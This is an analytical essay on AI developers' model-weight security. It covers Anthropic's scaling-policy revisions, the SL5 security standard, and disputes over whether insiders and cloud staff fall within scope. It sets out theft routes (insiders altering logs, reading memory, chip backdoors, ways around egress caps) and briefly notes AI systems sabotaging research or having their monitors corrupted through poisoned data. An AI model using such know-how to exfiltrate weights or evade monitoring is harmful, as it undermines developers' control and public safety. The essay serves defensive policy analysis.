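The work on isolated systems matters most for protection against states, because the strictest levels of security involve disconnecting weights from the internet. In May, Anthropic postponed this work to focus on ordinary improvements, and it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years. By October, it had built test environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, had begun using some of the controls, and planned to run models for users in isolated environments soon. This is real progress, though the company assessed itself and withholds some details to avoid helping attackers.

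The rules allowed Anthropic to move the date, and it explained why it did. The same rules would let a company keep postponing its hardest security work for good reasons. Under the old policy, a security delay would eventually have delayed a model.

Anthropic thought its AI could reach the automated-research threshold as soon as early 2027, and expected to have met most of its goals by then. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. The company based this on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The announcement came before the January and July 2027 goals were due, and Anthropic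 itself recommends security of about SL4 at this threshold.

### When rivals' conduct would delay Anthropic

An appendix to the policy commits Anthropic to delay development and release in two situations involving models past the automated-research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, strong evidence shows that every competitor that has or is close to having such a model can make that argument. Anthropic must then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

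In its appendix, Anthropic makes a weaker commitment for cases where a rival adopts significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic would make a significant effort to match it, but would not necessarily delay a model. This makes a rival's stronger security a reason for Anthropic to improve its own, whereas OpenAI and Google DeepMind can cite lax rivals as a reason to accept weaker protection.

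The commitments leave a large gap. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals all cross the threshold within a few months, and one rival has excellent security while the other has hardly any. Anthropic would have no duty to wait, because it is not clearly ahead and not all its competitors are careful. Karnofsky describes the race in similar terms, with less cautious companies close behind the leaders. Anthropic would also need evidence about its rivals' unreleased models and confidential safeguards, which they have little reason to share. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions apply.

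In version 3.1, Anthropic added a reminder that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It slowed down at the end of November 2026, but press accounts differ on what it delayed. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's latest model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a delay in release to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking, and reported that chief executive Dario Amodei might extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

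The delay is evidence against the idea that a leading developer cannot slow down at all unless its rivals do. But six weeks is a small fraction of the years Karnofsky thought state-proof security might take, so the delay does not test his main claim.

### A trigger that became an aspiration

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress would have required at least ASL-4 security. Anthropic had to have that security in place or pause, unless it invoked its exemption for cases where rivals were acting recklessly. Under version 3.4, the threshold that replaced this one triggers research projects, monitoring and reports. Anthropic no longer commits to state-proof security itself, but hopes the industry will achieve it.

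GovAI describes this as a change of starting point. The old policy began with strong protections that Anthropic could lower if competitors fell short, while the new one begins with weaker protections that Anthropic will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing, because the new policy then keeps it at the lower level.

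Critics differ over how much the old promise was worth. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models were left, since Anthropic promises a good argument and then decides what counts as one. He did give some weight to the Risk Reports, the Roadmap and the need for senior approval of big advances. According to a follow-up to the essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, wrote that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

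Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* were angrier. One said the change broke a promise that people had based career decisions on. Another argued that a company isn't committed to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment at any time. A third found it remarkable that so few people had mentioned the money Anthropic's leaders stood to make from its stock market listing.

The most public criticism came in a statement of November 18, 2026, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Its organizers also cited the decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the organizers counted more than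 1,000 within a week. The statement is good evidence that the rewrite reduced trust in Anthropic, which matters because the policy relies on public embarrassment for enforcement.

Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause by one company was never a main goal of such policies, and that METR's original 2023 proposal let developers continue if reckless rivals forced them to. He doubts that any company would pause for long because of such a policy, and would rather admit this early. GovAI at first reacted negatively but came to a similar view. It thought that Anthropic probably would not have paused anyway, and that keeping the promise while relying on the exemption would have encouraged the company to play down its contribution to the danger.

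Karnofsky also expected more honest assessments once a finding of danger no longer forced the company to stop. The November announcement fits that prediction, since Anthropic declared a threshold met based on forecasts, without waiting for proof. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on confidential data, had already found it plausible that models from July had crossed the threshold, though it agreed that their catastrophic risk was low. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, while the public report stated only that the factor was less than 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

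### Who should set the levels

If careful companies cannot act alone, Anthropic's reasoning implies a need for regulation, and GovAI criticizes the company for pressing governments less than that reasoning requires. In version 3.4 of its framework, Anthropic does call for third parties to govern all leading developers. These third parties would decide which developers must submit a risk analysis and whether its arguments are good enough. Countries would align their standards of evidence, and auditors or standards bodies could start with voluntary reviews.

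Anthropic's proposed "regulatory ladder" would add outside testing, incident reporting and government oversight as capabilities grow, until the rules for the most advanced systems resembled those for nuclear energy or finance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation covering risk assessment, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside companies, limits on the speed of AI self-improvement, and the pace of the whole frontier. He still thinks a complete halt is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also argues that Anthropic can improve its rivals' behavior by staying in the lead. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says this almost always makes those companies more interested in the practice.

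A government could go further and set the hazard levels and required safeguards itself, as the US government does for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Developers could then no longer redefine a threshold as they approached it or grade their own security, and a careful company would not fall behind by complying. California's SB 53 sets neither the levels nor the safeguards, because it leaves the levels to each developer. Officials setting the rules would face the same ambiguous tests as the companies, however, and Anthropic abandoned fixed lists of controls for future models because it found them too rigid. Some commenters who had favored direct regulation since 2023 wanted to limit the computing power used in training, which officials can measure without judging what a model can do, but computing power is only a rough guide to danger.

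Karnofsky has found in policy discussions that legislators are much more willing to require practices that companies already follow than practices nobody has tried. If no developer builds security of about SL4, a law requiring it becomes less likely, so Anthropic may have weakened the case for the rule it recommends by withdrawing its promise. Karnofsky replies that, by withdrawing it, Anthropic also truthfully told regulators that companies cannot keep the danger low on their own. The test environments on the Roadmap could help resolve this difficulty, because a working example with a known loss of productivity would give legislators something specific to require.

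## The case for protecting weights against states now

Anthropic withdrew its promise to keep out state hackers because it saw no way to build the defenses in time. Others argue that because the defenses take years to build, work has to start before any model reaches the threshold that calls for them. They mostly want the buildings, chips and vetted staff in place so that a developer could move a dangerous model behind these defenses within months. Few of them want to lock away every current model.

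### Why a threshold comes too late

Six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have distilled US models since late 2024, extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests, according to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. This is good evidence that Chinese companies want the capabilities of American models, but it isn't evidence of weight theft, and a company that can imitate a model cheaply has less need to steal it.

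However, distillation only works on models that outsiders can query. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect that once AI can automate research, developers will gain more from using their best models in-house than from selling access to them. A rival state that wanted such a model would have to steal it.

The leading cyber powers have the resources to try to steal model weights. RAND's SL4 is meant to stop operations on the scale of 100 specialists working for a year with up to $10 million, and each of these states can run more than 100 such operations a year. SL5 is meant for the handful of operations they care about most, which might involve 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion. Chinese state-sponsored groups have also stayed undetected inside critical US networks for months or even years, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center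 Security*, a study by the think tank IAPS that drew on 21 experts.

A capability threshold is a poor trigger for security against states because a patient attacker can break in early and wait. A developer that raises its security when a model becomes dangerous may do so a year after an intruder got in. Someone who alters a chip during manufacture can also install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection, so defending against a state begins when a developer orders its chips, long before anyone trains the model that will run on them.

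Secure data centers also take years to build, and companies are quickly building ordinary ones. IAPS notes that US operators plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in AI data centers, and that security features are cheaper to include at the outset and sometimes impossible to add later. Location is hard to change too. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that today's investments may create dependencies that are too costly to reverse, and notes that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East in March 2026.

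The dates already look bad for the stepwise approach. Thiergart's group, the SL5 Task Force, wants American developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a project description by its host, the Institute for Security and Technology, predicted that SL5 would probably arrive after AI could automate AI research. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research. If the task force hits its target, SL5 will become reachable one to three years after that announcement. OpenAI and Anthropic are now at or just below SL3, according to security reviews described in Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026).

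### What the SL5 standard requires

SL4 already calls for hardware limits on outgoing data and four independent layers of defense. RAND's 2024 report offered a benchmark for SL5 but lacked the detail needed to build to it. The task force has begun to supply that detail, with help from security staff at frontier developers, former government officials and data center operators. It published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026.

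The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the catalog of security controls that US federal agencies use. An overlay adds instructions for a particular purpose without changing the catalog's text, so an organization that already follows the catalog can see what it would have to do differently. Thiergart and her co-authors chose 43 controls because they take longest to put in place. The controls come from 10 families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chain risk. A complete version would add most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, including the Defense Department's Impact Level 6 for classified data in the cloud.

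Under the plan, all work on an SL5 model takes place on a network with no outside connection, and the weights stay inside smaller "Weight Enclaves" within it. Training, running and examining the model all happen in an enclave. Researchers can't type code there interactively, because only tested and cryptographically signed programs may run. They can experiment more freely in the outer network, where AI-run research experiments would also take place.

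A hardware cap on data leaving each enclave, listed as control SC-7(10), is meant to work even if attackers have defeated every other control. The draft doesn't specify the cap. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the developer wants copying them to take ten years. The cap would be about 50 kilobits per second, roughly the speed of a dial-up modem. That would allow about 1,500 tokens of plain text a second, enough for 30 AI agents writing 50 tokens a second each. A thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size could copy them in two and a half years, which a patient state might accept, so the real cap might have to be lower.

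This cap severely limits a company that wants thousands of agents doing research. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to work within it, such as deleting the model's reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or sending out only a plan for less capable models to carry out. They acknowledge that the cap works only while the weights are much larger than the output that must leave.

People face similar limits under control PE-2(3), which allows only staff with the highest of five clearance levels to enter a secure area unescorted and requires two authorized people to be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors, must be escorted constantly and have their activities logged. An operative who got a job at the company would therefore have a colleague watching. The top clearance requires a disclosure form modeled on the one for government clearances, interviews, and repeat screening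 every 13 months.

Another control, SC-29, requires each encrypted link between buildings to pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw or backdoor in one product doesn't expose the traffic. The authors are still unsure whether long-distance links can withstand a state, and they don't allow enclaves at different sites to connect directly. Anything too large for the outgoing cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. Developers that spread one training run across several sites might have to stop doing so, or carry drives between the sites every day.

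### What weight security leaves exposed

These measures protect a model's weights, which are a large file, but the techniques used to make the model take up much less data. RAND calls these techniques algorithmic insights, and its 2026 study of how to protect them lists 44 ways an attacker could get one. Of these, 38 come from the researchers' work on weights. The six new ones include drawing insights out of people in conversation, hiring or pressuring former employees, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and watching or listening in on offices.

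An egress limit does nothing against these methods. The attention mechanism behind modern language models is simple enough that someone could leak it in a phone call. Such ideas are valuable because better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by about half every eight months. A state with its own chips and engineers might prefer the ideas to the model, because it could reuse them in every later model.

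Terrorists would get little from a stolen training recipe because they lack the computing power to train a frontier model, but stolen weights would be ready to run. Weight security therefore helps most against the danger that capability thresholds were written to address, the use of a stolen copy to cause a catastrophe. It does less to keep a rival state from catching up, so arguing for SL5 on grounds of national advantage also means arguing for protecting the recipe.

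Insight security is harder on the staff. For its two highest levels, RAND lists soundproofed and radio-shielded rooms, reviews of social media posts, travel restrictions and a duty to report relationships. At the top level, nobody works on the most sensitive ideas from home, and the company may need living quarters on site. The 20 experts RAND consulted mostly agreed about the lower levels. At the higher levels, traditional cybersecurity specialists questioned whether shielded facilities were worth the money, while people with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought them essential.

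A developer doesn't have to protect its weights and its insights at the same level. RAND gives the example of a company that keeps its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. That would be defensible if the main worry is misuse.

### Whether anyone can stop a top state

A company may be unable to keep weights it uses every day from a determined state, because chips must hold the weights unencrypted while they calculate, software needs updates, and technicians need access. IAPS points out that foreign hackers frequently breach even high-security government systems. Some of the experts RAND consulted in 2024 thought no system could seriously hinder states' highest-priority operations.

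The case for SL5 doesn't require it to always work, and RAND's tentative definition doesn't claim that it would. Even SL4, if it worked as defined, would limit a state that can run more than a hundred serious operations a year to the few it can staff at the very top level. That would help developers a great deal, even if some of those few succeeded.

The risk from theft also depends on who ends up with the model. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a LessWrong post by a staff member of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argues that a state that steals a powerful model would not want terrorists to have it and would hopefully guard its copy. That offers some reassurance about small groups using the model to make biological weapons, but none about what the state itself might do with it.

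The objection is weaker for data centers that only run finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes building these to SL5, with one-way data links, fixed software and very few people allowed inside. RAND thinks developers can build them with proven technology today, whereas in 2024 it said that running models in regular service at SL5 would take more research and development. It recommends them for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects, since their limits make them unsuitable for general use. Training and research remain hard to secure because they require constant changes to the model and its software.

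A model safe from theft could still be open to sabotage, as the Apollo author points out. Outgoing traffic can be tiny, but training requires huge amounts of outside data, where an attacker could hide something that corrupts the model or the systems monitoring it. The SL5 draft keeps outside data in a separate staging area until it passes screening, but acknowledges that no current screening method is good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

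### Slower research and the risk of losing the lead

The Apollo author describes what strict security would do to a research team. Staff would wait for approval of experiments and tools. They could export little data, in case it revealed the weights, and they would hear less about other teams' results. Safety research might suffer most, since much of it involves probing the most capable model available, which the fewest people could access. The author still considers this a small sacrifice for a company building something that could cause extreme harm.

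Companies in a close race may disagree because they fear, as Anthropic did, that less careful rivals would move ahead. IFP, a US think tank, adds that a company bears only a fraction of the harm if a state steals its model, so it will spend less on security than is best for everyone.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much SL5 would slow research. The experts who discussed insight security with RAND mostly agreed that the burden would be heavy but disagreed about whether it was justified. Anthropic's tests of isolated systems are supposed to measure lost productivity, which would provide the first solid figure.

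IFP expects full-scale SL5 data centers to take "tens of billions" in funding. That is an enormous sum for a security project, but the industry already plans to spend hundreds of billions every year. Delay costs money too. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a 100-megawatt US data center a year late would cost more than $500 million over its lifetime, or more than 5% of its value. The estimate is for delays in general, such as waiting for a power connection. If the loss grew in proportion to size, a one-gigawatt site held up for a year by security requirements would lose more than $5 billion.

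For a developer that cares only about its lead, whether isolation is worthwhile depends on how likely theft is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader is 12 months ahead and that isolation slows its research by 20%, a loss of about 2.4 months of progress a year. A theft could wipe out all 12 months. If isolation reliably prevented theft, it would be worthwhile once the yearly chance of theft without it passed 20%. A developer that expects theft to be less likely than that, or isolation to slow its research more, would rationally refuse unless someone made it count the harm to everyone else.

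The SL5 Task Force and IFP try to avoid the trade-off by having developers prepare the facilities now but keep working as usual. A developer would switch to SL5 only when a model called for it, within six months of the decision. IFP argues that this doesn't in itself slow AI progress. The approach would shorten the gap after a threshold is crossed from years to months, but a state could still steal the weights during the switch. It also means paying for buildings and special chips that a company might never fully use. A government that wanted the option could pay for it, and IFP proposes facilities that the government would own and run through partnerships like those behind the national laboratories.

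### Parts that nobody sells yet

SL5 needs equipment that is scarce or doesn't exist. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to protect the weights even after an attacker has taken over the computer that houses them. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips don't do this fully because part of their protection depends on that computer's main processor, and manufacturers' security claims for commercial chips don't cover physical attacks. The missing protections take years to develop and have to be added before a chip's design is final. Developers can avoid part of the problem by running only a small set of programs that they have checked for leaks, though this complicates their own work.

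Securing software is at least as difficult. RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL5 called for code only from the company itself or from extremely reliable suppliers. The Apollo author doubts that this is practical, because researchers use a very long list of programs, many of them maintained by individuals in their spare time. If the company rewrote them all, its versions would have far fewer users to notice flaws, and the new code might be easier to attack.

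Only government agencies and their contractors can get some of the best equipment, such as encryption devices that the NSA certifies for classified use, and the same is broadly true of the Pentagon's trusted chip factories. Data centers also rely on components from China, which IAPS wants governments to identify and replace. RAND called in 2024 for hardware modules designed to guard weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, still describes them as something to develop.

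The shortage of suppliers is a good reason to doubt the 2028 target, but it doesn't justify waiting, because manufacturers have no reason to make such parts until customers ask for them, and a developer that asks after its chips are finished is too late. A shared specification would help, because several buyers could then ask for the same thing. IAPS found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centers. NIST, the US standards agency, has since released a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), that examines the threats and gives basic recommendations. The agenda for a NIST workshop on the subject (NIST, 2026) includes a talk on the SL5 overlay.

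### What a prototype would have to show

IFP suggests starting with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. These sites could also serve as emergency shelters for models that turn out to be dangerous after training, but moving a model there wouldn't help if a state had already copied its weights during training at a less secure site.

A useful pilot would run a current frontier model in the facility for several months while researchers did real work on it. Its operators would publish how much slower the work was than the same work outside. They would also need to rehearse the switch by moving a model and its staff into the facility, starting from normal operations, because the option depends on the six-month figure, which nobody has tested.

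Defences against states have to be tested once they are in place. IFP proposes quarterly exercises in which the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack strategically important AI systems using zero-days, physical break-ins and social engineering. In some tests, they would also have insiders' login details. Commercial testers can't replicate a state's attacks, so an exercise without government attackers would provide little evidence about whether a system meets SL5.

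Even if a government team failed to steal the weights, that would be limited evidence that they are secure. If each attempt had a one-in-five chance of success, twelve quarterly exercises over three years would all fail about 7% of the time. An exercise is also unlikely to involve 1,000 specialists for several years. The better method is to give the testers a head start. They could begin with full control of the computer around the AI chips and see whether the weights stay protected. In another round, they could have help from a cleared employee, or permission to send out data undetected for a month to check that the hardware cap holds. These tests would require each layer to hold on its own, as SL5 needs it to when a state has already beaten the others.

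People outside the company should judge whether its security meets the standard. Under the SL5 draft, a developer's own security chief or site manager certifies that a building complies. The draft lists as an open question whether self-certification gives any real assurance compared with government accreditation.

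## Which attackers and insiders the commitments cover

Advocates of SL5 want defenses that hold even if a government has recruited someone inside the company. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard is less demanding. It requires Anthropic to be highly protected against some kinds of thieves but excludes others. Anthropic widened the exclusions eight days before the standard took effect. Six months later, a dispute began over whether they also cover staff at the cloud companies that host the weights.

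### Who is in scope

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied from May 2025 to February 2026, has the most exact list.

| Possible thief | Status under version 2.2 |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists (politically motivated hackers) | In scope |
| Criminal hacker groups and organized cybercrime | In scope |
| Terrorist organizations | In scope |
| Corporate espionage teams | In scope |
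| State-sponsored programs using broad, untargeted methods | In scope |
| Employees without access to systems that process weights ("basic" insiders) | In scope |
| Employees who have such access or can request it ("sophisticated" insiders) | Out of scope since May 14, 2025 |
| Insiders working for a government | Out of scope; before May 14, 2025, only "highly sophisticated" ones |
| State-sponsored programs that specifically target Anthropic | Out of scope |
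| About ten non-state groups with a state's resources or backing that can devise new attacks using zero-days | Out of scope |
| Staff and executives of cloud companies that host the weights | Disputed |

For state attackers, coverage depends more on the method than on the attacker's identity. Anthropic's commitments cover an intelligence agency that sends the same malicious email to thousands of companies, but not one that builds a new attack to target Anthropic or recruits an Anthropic employee.

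Anthropic doesn't name the ten or so non-state groups it excludes, so readers can't tell which gangs it considers too strong to cover. The number may also be out of date. The commitment still covers gangs that use AI to find zero-days but lack a state's budget or backing, so it has probably become harder to keep since 2025.

Anthropic may still have defenses against groups it leaves out of scope, but it doesn't claim to be highly protected against them. An engineer who can work with the weights still needs a colleague's approval for access. In October 2024, Anthropic also planned a program to encourage staff to report insider risks, and wanted outside experts to stage attacks, including theft by an insider.

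The list is less clear about attacks that involve more than one group. If a criminal gang hacks the account of an engineer who has access to the weights, the gang is the only thief, so the attack should be in scope. If the gang bribes the engineer instead, the thieves include an organized crime group, which is in scope, and a sophisticated insider, who isn't. Anthropic doesn't specify which of them determines whether the attack is in scope.

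The two definitions of insider also overlap. A basic insider doesn't have access to systems that process weights, while a sophisticated insider has that access or can request it temporarily. An engineer who could request access but hasn't fits both definitions, and so is both in scope and out of scope.

### The change of May 14, 2025

Before version 2.2, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning insiders who were both highly sophisticated and working for a state. Version 2.2 excludes insiders who meet either condition. Since May 14, for example, the commitment has no longer covered an engineer with access to the weights who wants to sell them to a gang with no government involvement.

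The meaning of "sophisticated" also seems to have changed. It usually describes skill, but the new footnote defines it by access. Under this definition, a junior engineer who can ask to work with the weights is a sophisticated insider, while an expert hacker in the marketing department is a basic one.

Anthropic called the amendment "a minor revision, amending a footnote". Its significance depends on how many employees have or can request access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic hasn't published that number or explained what counts as such a system. A critic on the discussion forum LessWrong guessed that the phrase covers anyone who can work on the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, which might be a large share of the technical staff. The critic also suspected from the timing that Anthropic could not have met the older wording.

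The same critic pointed out a less obvious drawback. Employees who care about security can judge it by asking themselves how easily they could steal the weights. Once the standard no longer covers theft by employees, finding that it would be easy isn't evidence that the company has broken its promise, so they have weaker grounds for complaint.

### Anthropic's reasons for leaving insiders out

Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. For the CBRN-3 threshold, which concerns help to people with basic technical training, it argued that the danger comes from large numbers of users gaining access to a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft.

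Even if that is right, it isn't a reason to treat insiders differently from other thieves. A criminal gang with a stolen model is equally dangerous whether it broke in or bought the files from an engineer, and Anthropic kept gangs in scope. An insider could also give many people an unguarded model with a single theft, by posting the weights online.

Holden Karnofsky gave a better defense in the later dispute about cloud companies. He was mainly worried about individuals and small groups of terrorists, and thought that security against most opportunistic attackers was enough to stop them from getting a model of this ability. To get the weights from an insider, a terrorist group would have to find and recruit one of a limited number of people whom the company has its own reasons to vet. That is a good argument as long as the number is small and none of those people wants to publish the weights.

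Anthropic's next reason was that the "relatively small number" of employees who might be capable of theft does not significantly affect the level of risk. Anthropic gave no figure, so the public cannot check this claim. The claim also covers only employees who might decide to steal. Hackers commonly get in by taking over an employee's account, so a control that would stop a dishonest engineer often also stops a hacker using an honest engineer's account. A company that designs its security without dishonest engineers in mind may therefore be weaker against the gangs it does promise to stop.

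The last reason concerned AI R&D-4, the threshold for a model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic wrote that the dangers at this level generally come from AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company and don't depend on stolen weights.

This is the weakest of the reasons, because the safeguard Anthropic chose for AI R&D-4 was the ASL-3 Security Standard, which is meant to prevent theft. Anthropic also required a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals, and that case would have been enough if theft hardly mattered at this threshold. A stolen model of this kind could also speed up the research of a less careful developer, which could then build more dangerous models.

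Under version 2.2, ASL-3 security would also have been enough for AI research capabilities from the AI R&D-4 threshold until a model could compress two years of progress into one, when Anthropic would have needed at least ASL-4. Models could become much more useful to a thief between those two thresholds without any change in the security Anthropic had promised. Anthropic was getting close to the lower threshold in February 2026, when it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4 but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult".

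Excluding insiders was therefore easier to justify for biological weapons than for AI research. Anthropic could have put insiders out of scope at CBRN-3 and in scope at AI R&D-4, but it used one standard for both thresholds.

### Are a cloud company's staff insiders?

Besides running Claude on its own computers, Anthropic offers it through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so those companies' data centers hold copies of the weights. All three also develop their own AI models.

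Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* there in November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced a partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia. He had sent Anthropic an earlier version one or two months before, and Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety policies, had already raised the issue publicly.

Habryka's argument starts from Anthropic's promise to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams. Claude is available in so many cloud regions that its weights must be in many ordinary data centers, probably without the extra precautions of high-security government clouds. If a senior executive at one of the cloud companies ordered a theft, the company's employees could get to the machines and alter the access logs, or redirect network traffic so that a new copy of the model ended up on a different computer.

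Once thieves have physical access to a machine, it is very hard to stop them from reading its memory. Habryka cited an Anthropic paper on how to make such theft nearly impossible, and noted that most of its recommendations were not yet standard practice. He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its policy. He didn't consider this especially reckless and wasn't sure whether better security at Anthropic would be good for the world, but he objected that the company wasn't doing what it had promised.

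Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including in the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant that no cloud company could extract the weights even if its top management wanted to. According to Habryka, Clinton answered that the May 14 amendment, which had put sophisticated insiders out of scope, addressed the concern.

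The first defense is that Anthropic's protection extends to the cloud companies, and the second is that Anthropic doesn't have to stop this kind of thief. Karnofsky relied on the second. He wrote that the amendment put the attack Habryka described out of scope, and that this was separate from Clinton's point about security at cloud partners. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI was far more capable.

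#### What the policy's wording supports

Karnofsky's position depends on counting a cloud company's executives as "insiders" of Anthropic. He cited a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which covers people with authorized access to an organization's resources, including some who don't work for it. He also thought this was a natural category, because much of what makes insiders hard to stop is the same whoever employs them.

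Habryka replied that he had asked between 5 and 15 people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and that none had read the policy this way. He argued that if executives at any company hosting the weights counted as insiders, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to the heads of rival companies without breaking its promise. He noted that in the RAND report on securing weights, "insiders" almost always means employees, although one passage gives employees only as an example.

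Anthropic's policy mostly supports Habryka's reading. The footnote that defines insiders is attached to the words "internal employees". The older ASL-2 standard deals with insider risk under "Workforce" and with vendors under "Supply chain". ASL-3 also has a separate requirement for "third-party environments", under which Anthropic must document how its models will meet the criteria even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. This requirement extends the promise to wherever the weights are, so it would make little sense for the promise to stop covering a partner's staff once the weights moved to that partner.

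On the other hand, the definitions sort insiders by their access without specifying who must employ them. Nothing in the footnote would correct a reader who starts from CISA's usage. Anthropic's officials interpret ambiguous wording, so the company had the right to settle the question in its own favor, but it was also supposed to try to clarify the wording in the next update.

#### Authorized access

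Habryka and Karnofsky turned out to be counting different people as sophisticated insiders. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while Habryka and the people he had asked expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that Anthropic's own staff would outnumber outsiders, and that he didn't think thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to weights. Habryka pointed out that the footnote refers to access to the systems that process weights, not authorized access to the weights themselves. A data center technician may well have access to those systems.

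The size of the group matters because each additional person could steal the weights. If each person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 0.7% a year with 75 people and about 22% with 2,500. The individual risk is invented, and a cloud technician may be less able to steal weights than an Anthropic engineer, but a promise that leaves out 2,500 people still has a much larger gap than one that leaves out 75.

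Karnofsky then conceded part of the point. He had been thinking of sophisticated insiders as people with authorized access to the weights, and even after asking around he wasn't sure why the policy was worded otherwise. He considered a partner's employees in scope if they could physically reach the machines but had no authorized access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he added that this wasn't his decision and that he didn't know every detail of how the company had vetted its partners' controls.

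This clarification narrowed the exception but made the promise harder to keep, because if the technicians are in scope, Anthropic must be highly protected against a technician who opens up a server. Another commenter argued that good cloud companies already provide this protection. Amazon designed its Nitro computers so that even its most privileged staff can't access customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in the design that would undermine the claim. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to the hardware have a long history of successful attacks. He thought a moderately skilled team could read the weights from a typical machine while it was running Claude.

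#### What stayed unresolved

On Habryka's reading of the final position, Anthropic's commitment still left out hundreds of people, or possibly only tens, who worked for other companies and might have a motive to steal the weights. He couldn't give a more exact number because Anthropic had not said who at its partners has authorized access. Karnofsky added that Anthropic would still consider a theft by someone outside the commitment's scope to be a security incident.

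Karnofsky said that a theft ordered by a cloud company's executives was out of scope, and later that the company's technicians were in scope. In the attack Habryka described, an executive gives the order and technicians carry it out. Nobody at Anthropic explained in the thread whether the executive's order or the technicians' involvement decides if the promise applies.

Few people would expect such a theft soon. Habryka put the chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%, and thought it would be a scandal on the scale of Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. But Anthropic defined its promise by the type of attacker, not the likelihood of an attack. The promise covers an espionage team at a car company, which would have little use for Claude's weights, so it would be odd to exclude such teams at the companies that already store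 the weights and have the most use for them.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe insiders

OpenAI's phrase "external and internal adversaries" is broad enough to cover any employee, but it sets no level of protection, so nobody could show that a theft by an engineer broke the promise. OpenAI also rents much of its computing power from other companies, and the phrase does not specify whether their technicians count as internal, external or neither.

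Google DeepMind's Security Level 2+ covers staff with sensitive access, the kind of employee Anthropic excluded in May 2025. Cloud staff also matter less for Google because it runs its own data centers, so the technicians and executives work for the same group. However, Google only recommends this level, whereas Anthropic made a firm commitment that covers fewer people.

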